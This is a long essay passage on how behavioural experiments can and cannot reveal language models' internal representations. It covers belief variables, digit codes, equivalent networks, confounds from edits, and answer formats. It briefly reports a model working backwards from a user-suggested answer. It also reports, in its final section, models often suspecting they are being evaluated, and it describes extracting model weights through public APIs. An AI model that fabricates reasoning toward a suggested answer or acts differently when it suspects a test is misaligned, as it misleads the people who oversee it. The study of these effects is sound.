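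The test's design also favours black-box methods, because a prompt edit defines the right answer to every question. Anyone who can query the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect, and the CHIVE results are a good reason to do so where a clean edit exists. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when a model may have behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

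### One degree of belief behind many answers

Each of these experiments explains a single behaviour. A latent-variable claim covers many behaviours at once, so testing it requires many different prompts about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

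- patients who may have chronic kidney disease;
- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf;
- social science experiments in which either of two conditions might produce the higher average result.

For each case, they asked for 16 different outputs. Three were judgements of how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in groups of three that should lead to the same choice. For example, one prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another said that missing a case would be four times as costly as an unnecessary screening. The third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth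 taking when:

4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.2

A consistent decision-maker would therefore switch from "no" to "yes" at the same degree of belief in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder assigned each case a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that:

logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

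Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Under this formula, "yes" always becomes more likely as z rises. Each decision has its own switching point, set by α and β together, and β determines how sharp the switch is. These restrictions make the test meaningful, because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the formula were flexible enough.

After fitting the formulas to one set of cases, the researchers tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three likelihood judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers.

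Smolin and Wilder's predictions for the most capable models remained accurate on a type of decision prompt or a domain left out of the fitting. Adding a second latent number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often treated equivalent prompts differently. For instance, they required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently.

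This is good evidence for a latent-variable claim about the stronger models, at least for one-off decisions of this kind. The test could have failed, and for the weaker models it partly did. But the result does not support a representation claim. A program could answer each of the 16 questions with a separate formula, where all the formulas weight the patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes in similar ways. It would never calculate an overall degree of belief, but z would still predict its answers well because the same facts drive all of them.

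The prompts also told the models to give their reasoning before answering. A model could have written out a new estimate each time and then acted on it, in which case the quantity would be partly in the text. Smolin and Wilder do not try to resolve whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state.

Another of their experiments suggests that z is not a fixed property of a model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probability estimates after each passage. For a typical case, about half of the variation in the estimates depended on which passage came before them. A degree of belief inferred this way may therefore describe one conversation better than it describes the model in general.

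### From arithmetic errors to internal digits

A model's behaviour can provide evidence about its internals when rival accounts of them predict different outputs. Anthropic researchers took this approach in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave the model two problems, each with an answer suggested by the user. Their analysis of its internal activity indicated that it calculated the square root of 0.64 but worked backwards from the suggested answer for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. When they changed the suggested answers, the model's reasoning followed the new suggestion in the cosine problem, while its answer to the square root problem remained correct, as the analysis had predicted.

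*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from a model's errors to its internal representations. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If a model stored numbers as imprecise quantities, we would expect its wrong answers to be close to 833 in value, such as 831 or 834. If it stored each digit separately, we would expect one digit to be wrong, as in 823 or 633.

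When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o, a closed model, showed a similar pattern of errors when adding 15 numbers. Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If it had compared quantities, the hundreds should have been the easiest.

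The researchers then looked inside Llama 3 8B and another open model, Mistral 7B. They trained probes that place each digit d at a point on a circle:

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

On new numbers, these probes read every digit correctly 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was correct less than 1 per cent of the time. The Llama result is especially informative because Llama receives every number up to 999 as a single token, not as separate digits.

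Levy and Geva tested whether Llama used these circles by moving one digit halfway round its circle while the model calculated a sum such as "375 + 0". Moving the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half, whereas a random number would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time. The digit code therefore influences the output, but the modest success rate suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways.

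In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that models also calculate the digits separately. They identified groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds, and copied the activity of one group from one sum into another. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231, but copying the units group's activity from a sum whose answer is 773 changed the answer to 573. In additions, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. However, the groups were large and mostly did not handle carrying. When the copied units should have added one to the tens, the tens digit usually stayed the same.

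Levy and Geva went further and contrasted the digit code with a representation of the number's value, but later work has weakened that contrast. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues used a probe built from waves of many different lengths. It recovered whole numbers almost perfectly from the first layer's input in most of the models they tested, so Levy and Geva may have failed to read whole numbers because of the shape of their probe. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also found that digits affected how models arrange numbers internally, but size mattered much more. A number's size, on a logarithmic scale, explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between numbers, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent.

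The two descriptions are compatible because a set of circles can encode both digits and values. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit, and one that repeats every 100 gives the last two. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix and add by combining the helices of the two numbers. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, illustrates calculation on circles with 6 + 8 in its explainer *a geometric calculator*. The model separately computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The only digit that fits both is 4, the last digit of 14.

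Llama-3.1-8B even uses this method for questions about months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when asked "What month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circles it adds with have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although a year has 12 months. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity from "6 + 8 =" into a different question about months, it tended to answer "February".

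The code varies between models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an answer could be changed by altering only the directions in a model's internal activity that follow such repeating patterns. These directions accounted for 84 per cent of the effect of altering the full set of number-related directions in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 per cent in Gemma 4 12B. The errors in Llama 3 8B correctly pointed to a digit code that researchers could then find and manipulate. GPT-4o's similar errors make such a code plausible there too, but outside researchers cannot check whether it exists or what form it takes without access to the model's internals.

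## Why can the same behaviour come from different internal representations?

The uncertainty about how GPT-4o stores numbers is an example of a general problem. For any network, someone could in principle build another that gives the same output for every input but encodes the information differently inside.

### The equivalence argument

Any network's calculation divides into two stages. The first stage, h, turns an input x into internal activity, and the second, g, turns that activity into an output, so the whole network calculates g(h(x)). The argument has six steps:

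1. Choose an invertible map T, which is a recoding with an exact inverse, T⁻¹.
2. Build a second network whose first stage applies h and then T, and whose second stage applies T⁻¹ and then g.
3. For every input x, g(T⁻¹(T(h(x)))) = g(h(x)).
4. The two networks therefore give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every query, including every edited one.
5. Any conclusion that rests on outputs alone must be the same for both networks.
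6. If a representation claim is true of one network and false of the other, no set of queries can settle it.

Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this argument covers direct queries too, however many the researcher sends.

One can question whether a recoding ever makes a claim about representation false, because T has an inverse and therefore preserves mutual information. If the original activity carried one bit about negation, the recoded activity does too. The recoding changes only the form of the information, which determines how easily a probe or a later layer can read it.

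For example, suppose two models rate four film reviews, and each represents a review internally with two numbers. In model A, the first number is 1 if the review contains "not", and the second is 1 if it contains "good" instead of "bad". The rating is positive if the two numbers differ. Model B keeps the second number but replaces the first with a 1 if model A's numbers differ and a 0 if they match. This recoding can be reversed, because model B's two numbers differ exactly when the review contains "not".

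| Review | Model A | Model B | Rating from both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | positive |
| The film was not good | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | negative |
| The film was bad | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | negative |
| The film was not bad | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | positive |

A researcher now trains a linear probe for negation, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. In model A, the probe can use the first number alone to classify all four reviews correctly. In model B, no weights separate the negated reviews from the others. The states for the two negated reviews, (0, 1) and (1, 0), add up to (1, 1), and so do the states for the other two. Both pairs therefore have the same average score for any weights, so the probe can't put one pair above the threshold and the other below it.

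Activation patching also distinguishes the models. If the researcher copies the first number from "The film was not bad" into a run of "The film was good", model A's rating turns negative, but model B's stays positive because its first number was already 1.

Networks can also reach the same answers through intermediate results that carry different information. For example, two models might rate the eight versions of "It is not true that the film was not good" that come from keeping or dropping each negation and ending with "good" or "bad". Model C first works out whether the inner statement praises the film, then reverses the result if the review begins with "It is not true that". Model D first works out whether the number of negations is odd, then reverses the meaning of "good" or "bad" if it is. Both models give the same rating to all eight reviews. If the eight are equally common, model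 C's intermediate result carries one bit of information about whether the inner statement is praise, while model D's carries none. A representation claim about the inner statement could therefore be true of model C but would be false of model D.

### Equivalent versions of real models

The design of language models allows some different internal representations to produce the same behaviour. In an attention head, each token has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The head calculates how much one token draws on another by multiplying the matching entries of the first token's query and the second token's key, then adding the results. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If different weights doubled the first entry of every query and halved the first entry of every key, this query and key would become (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), but the total would still be 5.

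Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such changes alter the angles between keys without affecting the output. One memory-saving method uses these angles to decide which tokens a model should discard, so it could discard different tokens in two models that otherwise behave identically. Yao and colleagues conclude that if a property varies among equivalent versions of a model, it belongs to a particular set of weights, not to the function the model computes. Researchers who want to generalise such a property need to show that it recurs across training runs.

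These changes are linear, unlike the recoding in model B. A linear recoding does not hide information from a linear probe, because training can adjust the probe's weights to compensate. But it can mislead a researcher who examines one neuron at a time.

### Block's machine and the imagery debate

Philosophers and psychologists were debating this problem decades before large language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its side sounds sensible. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It replies as an intelligent person would, but it produces every reply by retrieval alone.

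Block used the machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Some critics agree that the machine lacks intelligence but attribute this to its linguistic behaviour. The equivalence argument depends only on the weaker premise that two systems can behave alike while processing information differently.

Psychologists faced a practical version of the problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how the mind represents an imagined scene. One side thought it uses a picture-like code. The other thought it uses sentence-like descriptions, called propositions, and that the experience of an image is a by-product. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map and then shift their attention from one place on it to another. People took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning a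 picture.

John Anderson's *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle the question, because a different process can compensate for a different representation. For example, a list of distances would predict the same delays if the process that reads it took more steps for longer distances. An experiment therefore tests a representation and a process together, like h and g in the equivalence argument, and can favour one representation only if something else limits which processes are possible.

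Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson had wrongly assumed an invertible map between the states of the rival theories. The objection is serious because, if a picture-like code preserved exact distances while the propositions recorded only that the hut was north of the well, no process could recover the distances from the propositions, and the two theories would predict different behaviour. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credit just because it can account for the data that support images.

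Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of picture-like imagery, argued in 1979 that matching people's responses was too weak a test of a theory. He thought a theory should also specify the mind's basic operations and keep them the same from task to task. This would rule out many of the processes that someone could invent to rescue a particular code. Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

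Levy and Geva inferred from arithmetic errors that a model stores numbers as separate digits, assuming that mistakes affect whatever the model stores. A model that stored each number as a single quantity could make the same errors, but only if its later layers happened to distort those quantities by exact multiples of 10 or 100. Response times, which helped psychologists, are less useful here because a standard language model runs through the same layers for every token, whether the problem is easy or hard.

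### Two networks that draw the same skull

Equivalent networks can be found in practice as well as constructed on paper. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each produce a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every position on the grid.

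One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor selected favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that generated them. Visitors had no fixed target, but over many generations they arrived at recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues converted the networks for these three images into a standard layered form without changing their outputs.

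For each picture, they then trained a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to reproduce the picture. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. After 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels, the trained network's skull looked the same as the evolved network's.

The researchers also plotted each neuron's activity across all the pixels. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the layers contain irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues describe the evolved network as close to a "unified factored representation", which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They describe the trained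 network as having a "fractured entangled representation".

They then varied individual weights and redrew the pictures. In the evolved networks, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth, make the skull wink or swing the apple's stem. In the trained skull network, changing any weight only distorted the image.

The trained network might have had an equally orderly representation that was visible only along different axes, as the equivalence argument suggests. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the network's activity along the directions of greatest variation, but it became only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and found the same contrast between the networks. A simple rotation therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference, though these checks can't rule out a non-linear recoding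 like the one in model B.

The pairs of pictures do not match exactly. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) recreated the butterfly experiment and described the outputs as "nearly identical". Two networks could also respond differently to positions outside the frame, where the copy was not trained. The experiment therefore shows that networks with very different internal organisation can behave almost identically over the tested range. The evidence for exact equality on every input comes from the algebra.

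### Differences that appear with further training

Networks with matching outputs may respond differently to further training. Imagine two networks that both return the absolute value of a number. The first uses one slope for both positive and negative inputs, and the second stores a separate slope for each. Suppose we train both to return 1.2 for an input of 1, without any negative examples. The first network will then also return 1.2 for −1, while the second will still return 1.

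In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this kind of difference with small networks, including those from Picbreeder. They trained each network on part of its input range, towards a variation of the original pattern and then back, many times, while measuring the damage to the rest of the range. The tidier networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained networks that had started with equivalent outputs. This advantage depended on the variation suiting the network's organisation, and even a suitable variation could break that organisation if it was too large.

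On a dispositional view of concepts, two networks that respond identically to every input would seem to have the same concepts, whatever is inside them. Lehman and Stanley's result complicates this view because such networks can differ in their dispositions to change under training. A dispositionalist has to decide whether having a concept of symmetry includes a tendency to apply what is newly learned about one side of a picture to the other. Input perturbation experiments cannot measure that tendency because they leave the weights fixed. Outsiders could look for it if a company lets customers train their own copies of a model.

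### Do large models have fractured representations?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar problems, but their evidence is much weaker here. They asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for different kinds of objects.

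Their conclusion is a claim about representation based only on behaviour, so the equivalence argument applies to it. GPT-3 might have had a single procedure for addition but passed it the wrong number of geese. GPT-4 got the animals right, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it may have developed one general procedure or kept separate procedures that now cover more cases.

White-box evidence on whether language models have fractured representations is mixed. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, a kind of reuse that a fractured representation would lack. But Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The analysis found many narrow rules, some of which applied only to particular squares.

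### Ruling out candidates

Block's machine is not a realistic account of a language model, because it would have to store too much text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Storing only sensible text would not help much, because even with just ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 tokens.

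Behaviour also provides evidence against simple lookup tables. In an experiment Yetman describes, researchers retrained Othello-GPT without a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, although a table of memorised games would have had no entry for many of the positions. A table might handle those positions by retrieving the closest match, but Yetman argues that finding this match requires comparing features of the input with stored features, which already amounts to using representations.

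However, excluding tables does little to answer the equivalence argument, because many of the alternatives are compact. Model B is as small as model A, and the recoded attention head has as many weights as the original. Othello-GPT's success on unfamiliar games shows that it doesn't rely on a list of memorised games, but it could use either general rules or the many narrow ones that researchers later found.

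Knowing how developers trained a model can narrow the options further. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial data from five hidden processes. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of the processes' outputs, so no individual token revealed its five parts. A model could track every combination jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or track the processes separately, which takes 10. When the processes were independent, both representations allowed equally good predictions.

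The models learned the separate code. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their activity, compared with the 135 that a joint code would have needed. Even when the processes were not fully independent and the separate code made predictions worse, the models learned it first and added dimensions only gradually. For data like these, someone who knew how the models were trained could have made a good guess about their internal representations without examining them.

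Such guesses do not always work. Gradient descent found a compact code in Shai and colleagues' experiments but did not find the tidy solution for the skull, even though the network's layers could have represented it. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that similar image networks developed tidy internals only with certain patterns of connections and numbers of layers, and that the best number of layers varied by picture. Sheppard and colleagues made a butterfly network's internals more regular by adding a training objective that favoured compressible activity. Outsiders rarely know such details about a commercial model.

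A general preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify a model's internal representation either. Models A and B are about equally simple, since model A keeps the word "not" separate until the end and model B combines it with the adjective earlier. In the skull experiment, the trained network did not have the simplest available organisation.

### Internal facts that queries can recover

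We can still infer some facts about a model's internals from its outputs if we know enough about its architecture. At the last step, a typical language model multiplies its internal state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The length of the list, called the hidden dimension, limits how freely those scores can vary. For example, if a model with three possible tokens had only two internal numbers, u and v, its scores might be u, v and u + v. The third score would then be the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who saw this pattern across enough prompts could infer that the model had only two internal numbers.

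Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), used this idea to recover the hidden dimension of several commercial models through their public interfaces. They could also recover the final weights of some models, but only up to an invertible linear map, A, because:

W h = (W A)(A⁻¹ h)

This is the equivalence argument again. The queries reveal how many numbers the final state contains, but not what each number stands for.

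*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Researchers could then find the property in an open model and infer that a closed model with the same output probabilities also has it. Matching outputs alone are not enough, because models A and B give identical ratings but only model A has a linear code for negation. The theorem also cannot show that GPT-4o shares Llama 3 8B's digit code, because the two models' output probabilities differ.

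## What else changes when an input is edited?

The equivalence argument would hold even if every edit changed exactly one feature of the input, but real edits rarely change only one. Deleting "not" from "The film was really not good" removes the negation, but it also shortens the review and moves "good" closer to the start. If the rating changes, either of these side effects could be responsible instead of the missing negation. Such side effects are called confounds.

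The general remedy is a control edit, which has the same side effects as the test edit but leaves the feature under test alone. Here the researcher could delete "really" instead of "not". Both deletions shorten the review by one word and move "good" by one place, but only one removes the negation. The effect of the feature is then:

effect = P(y | test edit) − P(y | control edit)

If the probability of a positive rating is 0.95 without "not" and 0.04 without "really", the effect of the negation is 0.91. This assumes that the side effects are equally large in both versions and add to the effect of the feature. That is seldom exactly true, and "really" carries some emphasis of its own, so it is safer to try several control edits.

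### Changed characters and changed tokens

A small change in the characters can be a large change in the tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123, 456, 7 |
| 91234567 | 912, 345, 67 |

Adding a single digit to the front of a number can change every token in it. If the model's arithmetic then gets worse, the cause could be the new grouping of digits rather than the larger number. Writing the numbers with commas helps separate the two explanations. The tokeniser splits at each comma, so 1,234,567 and 91,234,567 differ only in their first token.

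Misspellings raise the same problem. If the tokeniser is public, a researcher can print the tokens of both versions and choose edits that change the fewest tokens. Otherwise, a control edit can help. To test whether a model still recognises the negation in "The film was nto good", the researcher could misspell "film" instead in a separate version. If both misspellings shift the rating by the same amount, the shift probably has little to do with negation.

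### Deleted words and unfamiliar text

Deletion can produce text unlike anything in a model's training data. The output may then reflect how the model handles strange text, not the information that the deletion removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose researchers train BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of single words, then measure each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The model never saw a lone mask token while learning this task, so its response to one depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Every importance score uses that response as its baseline.

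Earlier critics objected that a drop in performance could come from either the missing information or the unfamiliar input, and that nobody could tell which. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, the cause is clear because replacing the word changed the output. They object instead to how people interpret the score. Most readers expect it to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, but it may reflect an accident of the starting weights. On this view, the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to the edit, but does not establish that it is sensitive to the word itself.

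Hase and colleagues compared ways of removing 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens, chosen at random, from the inputs of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They used the loss of accuracy as a rough measure of how much the edited inputs differed from the models' training data. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with a mask or prevented the model from attending to them. Replacing a token's initial list of numbers with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking it.

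Surprisingly, filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, probably because the new words add their own meanings. For example, "The film was" could continue with "dull" as naturally as with "great". A natural-sounding replacement is therefore not necessarily neutral, and accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an edited input is to the model.

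As a remedy, Hase and colleagues favour training the model partly on inputs with most of their words removed. This raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average.

The retraining also changed what the importance tests appeared to show. In one task, models judged how two sentences related to each other, and the researchers searched for small sets of words that would keep a model confident in its original answer. With the best sets from a random search, ordinary models were about 1.5 points more confident than with the full text, while the retrained models were about 15 points less confident. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme, so a few words can look like sufficient evidence when they are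 not.

Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, but they can replace a word in several ways and check whether the result holds. ConceptX, for example, uses neutral words and antonyms as replacements. Current chatbots were trained on much more varied text than those early classifiers, so an input with a single missing word is probably less unusual relative to their training data. The problem is more serious for methods such as SPEX, which mask many words at once.

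### Length, position and emphasis

Experiments by Hase and colleagues also give some idea of how much shortening a text can matter. One method cut tokens out, so the remaining ones moved together. Another left every token in place but stopped the model from attending to the removed ones. When RoBERTa classified film reviews, its accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with the first method than with the second, although the same words were missing.

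Adding text has similar side effects. Suppose a researcher adds "The patient is a woman." to a medical question, and the model recommends a different treatment. The prompt is now longer, and the new sentence may separate the symptoms from the question. Mentioning the patient's sex may also suggest that it is relevant to the answer.

A researcher can remove these differences by comparing "The patient is a woman" with "The patient is a man", since both sentences have the same length, position and emphasis. This comparison tests whether the recommendation depends on which sex the prompt states, but not whether it depends on the prompt stating a sex at all. To test that, the researcher could use a control sentence such as "The patient is a tenant." In a separate test for position, the researcher can move the sentence around the prompt. If the recommendation changes only when the sentence comes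 last, the conclusion should include that condition.

### Rewriting one attribute changes others

Attributes such as politeness or helpfulness usually depend on a whole text, so swapping one word cannot change them cleanly. Researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text instead, changing only one attribute, but the rewriter usually changes more. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute it is supposed to change.

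Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for such changes by rewriting twice. They study reward models, which score possible responses and which developers use to train chatbots. To estimate how much an attribute affects the score, their method works as follows:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response so that it gains the attribute if it lacked it, or loses the attribute if it had it.
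3. Have the language model rewrite the result, to restore the attribute to its original state.
4. Score the two rewrites and set the original aside. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all the responses.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. Reber and colleagues deliberately added typos to the reviews that did. One of these reviews received the following scores:

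| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Great to see some | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see some | yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither contains typos. Comparing the original with the second rewrite also checks for side effects. Both start with a vowel, so the two-point gap between them must come from something else.

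Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the attribute. GPT-4o's typo corrections meet the first condition if they are equally common in both directions.

Other side effects could easily violate this assumption. Suppose a rewriter lengthens responses when making them more helpful and shortens them when making them less helpful. The two rewrites would then differ in length as well as helpfulness, so the second rewrite would not remove the confound. The assumption that effects add up fails if, for example, typos lower the scores of enthusiastic reviews more than those of hostile ones. RATE would then estimate the effect of enthusiasm in text without typos, which might differ from its effect in the original reviews.

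The vowel experiment supports the method where its assumptions are plausible. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier, which should respond little to the length of a review. As they selected reviews so that longer ones were more and more likely to be positive, RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards.

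Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models. The estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than those from a simple comparison of responses with and without each attribute. They conclude that reward models' apparent preference for long responses may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This result does not show how much the second rewrite contributed, because the simple comparison involved no rewriting.

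Double rewriting is practical for outsiders, since it needs only a rewriter and the model's scores. Producing both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. Someone still has to read samples and judge whether the rewriter changed the intended attribute. "Helpful" can mean polite, detailed or correct, so the wording of the instruction determines which of these the experiment tests.

### Answer formats and the order of options

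If two prompts use the same answer format, the format can determine how large a difference between the model's answers looks, or whether one appears at all, but it cannot by itself explain the difference.

The simplest case is a preference for whichever option comes first. Suppose a model chooses option A 80 per cent of the time when A comes first and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second. If coming first raises A's rate by as much as coming second lowers it, the model's rate without the position preference is the average, 60 per cent. A researcher who used only one order would conclude that the model either strongly prefers A or slightly prefers B.

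Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how question format affected the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. In some versions they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. A researcher who wanted to know which country's opinions a model resembled could therefore get a different result by reversing the options.

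Khan and colleagues also tested less direct evidence of cultural values. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and had the five models rate the letters. Asking the models to give reasons before rating produced effect sizes of up to 0.770, while changing the number of points on the rating scale produced at most 0.088. These figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different formulas to calculate them.

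Some of these changes are less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest. A model that writes out its reasons has more text to base its rating on. The researchers also varied whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and a coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter. GPT-4o's rewriting may have changed the quality of the letters along with their values.

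Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries and concluded that it valued lives unequally by nationality. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, in both orders, and asked the model to give its preference on a scale. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. When the scale had no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others.

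Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking was largely a product of the format. The neutral answers count strongly against the claim that GPT-4o would express a preference whenever someone asked. But they do not make the forced choices meaningless, because a model that was indifferent and chose at random should not consistently favour particular countries. The ranking may reflect a weak association that affects the answer only when the model cannot decline to choose. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to answer questions like this neutrally, whatever it would do in a real decision. The two formats support different claims about sensitivity, and neither establishes the model's true preference.

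Researchers can reduce these problems by showing the options in every order and testing both the edit and its control in each of several formats, with and without a neutral option. Khan and colleagues also recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their design and planned analysis before they collect results. This prevents them from trying many formats and reporting only the one with the most interesting effect.

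### Familiar puzzles and suspected tests

When a test item is well known, a model may respond to the original version instead of the edited one, as GPT-4o mini may have done with the altered trolley problem. A researcher could check this by rewriting the altered puzzle as a new story about a flood and a sluice gate. If the model solves the flood version but fails the trolley version, familiarity with the original puzzle is a likely cause of the failure.

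Even with new material, a model may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that this is now common. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

An edit can introduce a confound by making a model more or less likely to treat the prompt as a trick or an invented scenario. A model may treat a shutdown test as a trick, for example. Suppose a researcher changes a payment from £50 to £50 million to test whether a model takes more care with larger sums. The model may take more care because the second prompt looks more like an invented scenario. The control edit should add an equally far-fetched detail and leave the sum at £50. If the model treats both versions as equally suspect, suspicion is less likely to explain the difference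 in care, but the result may not apply to ordinary use.

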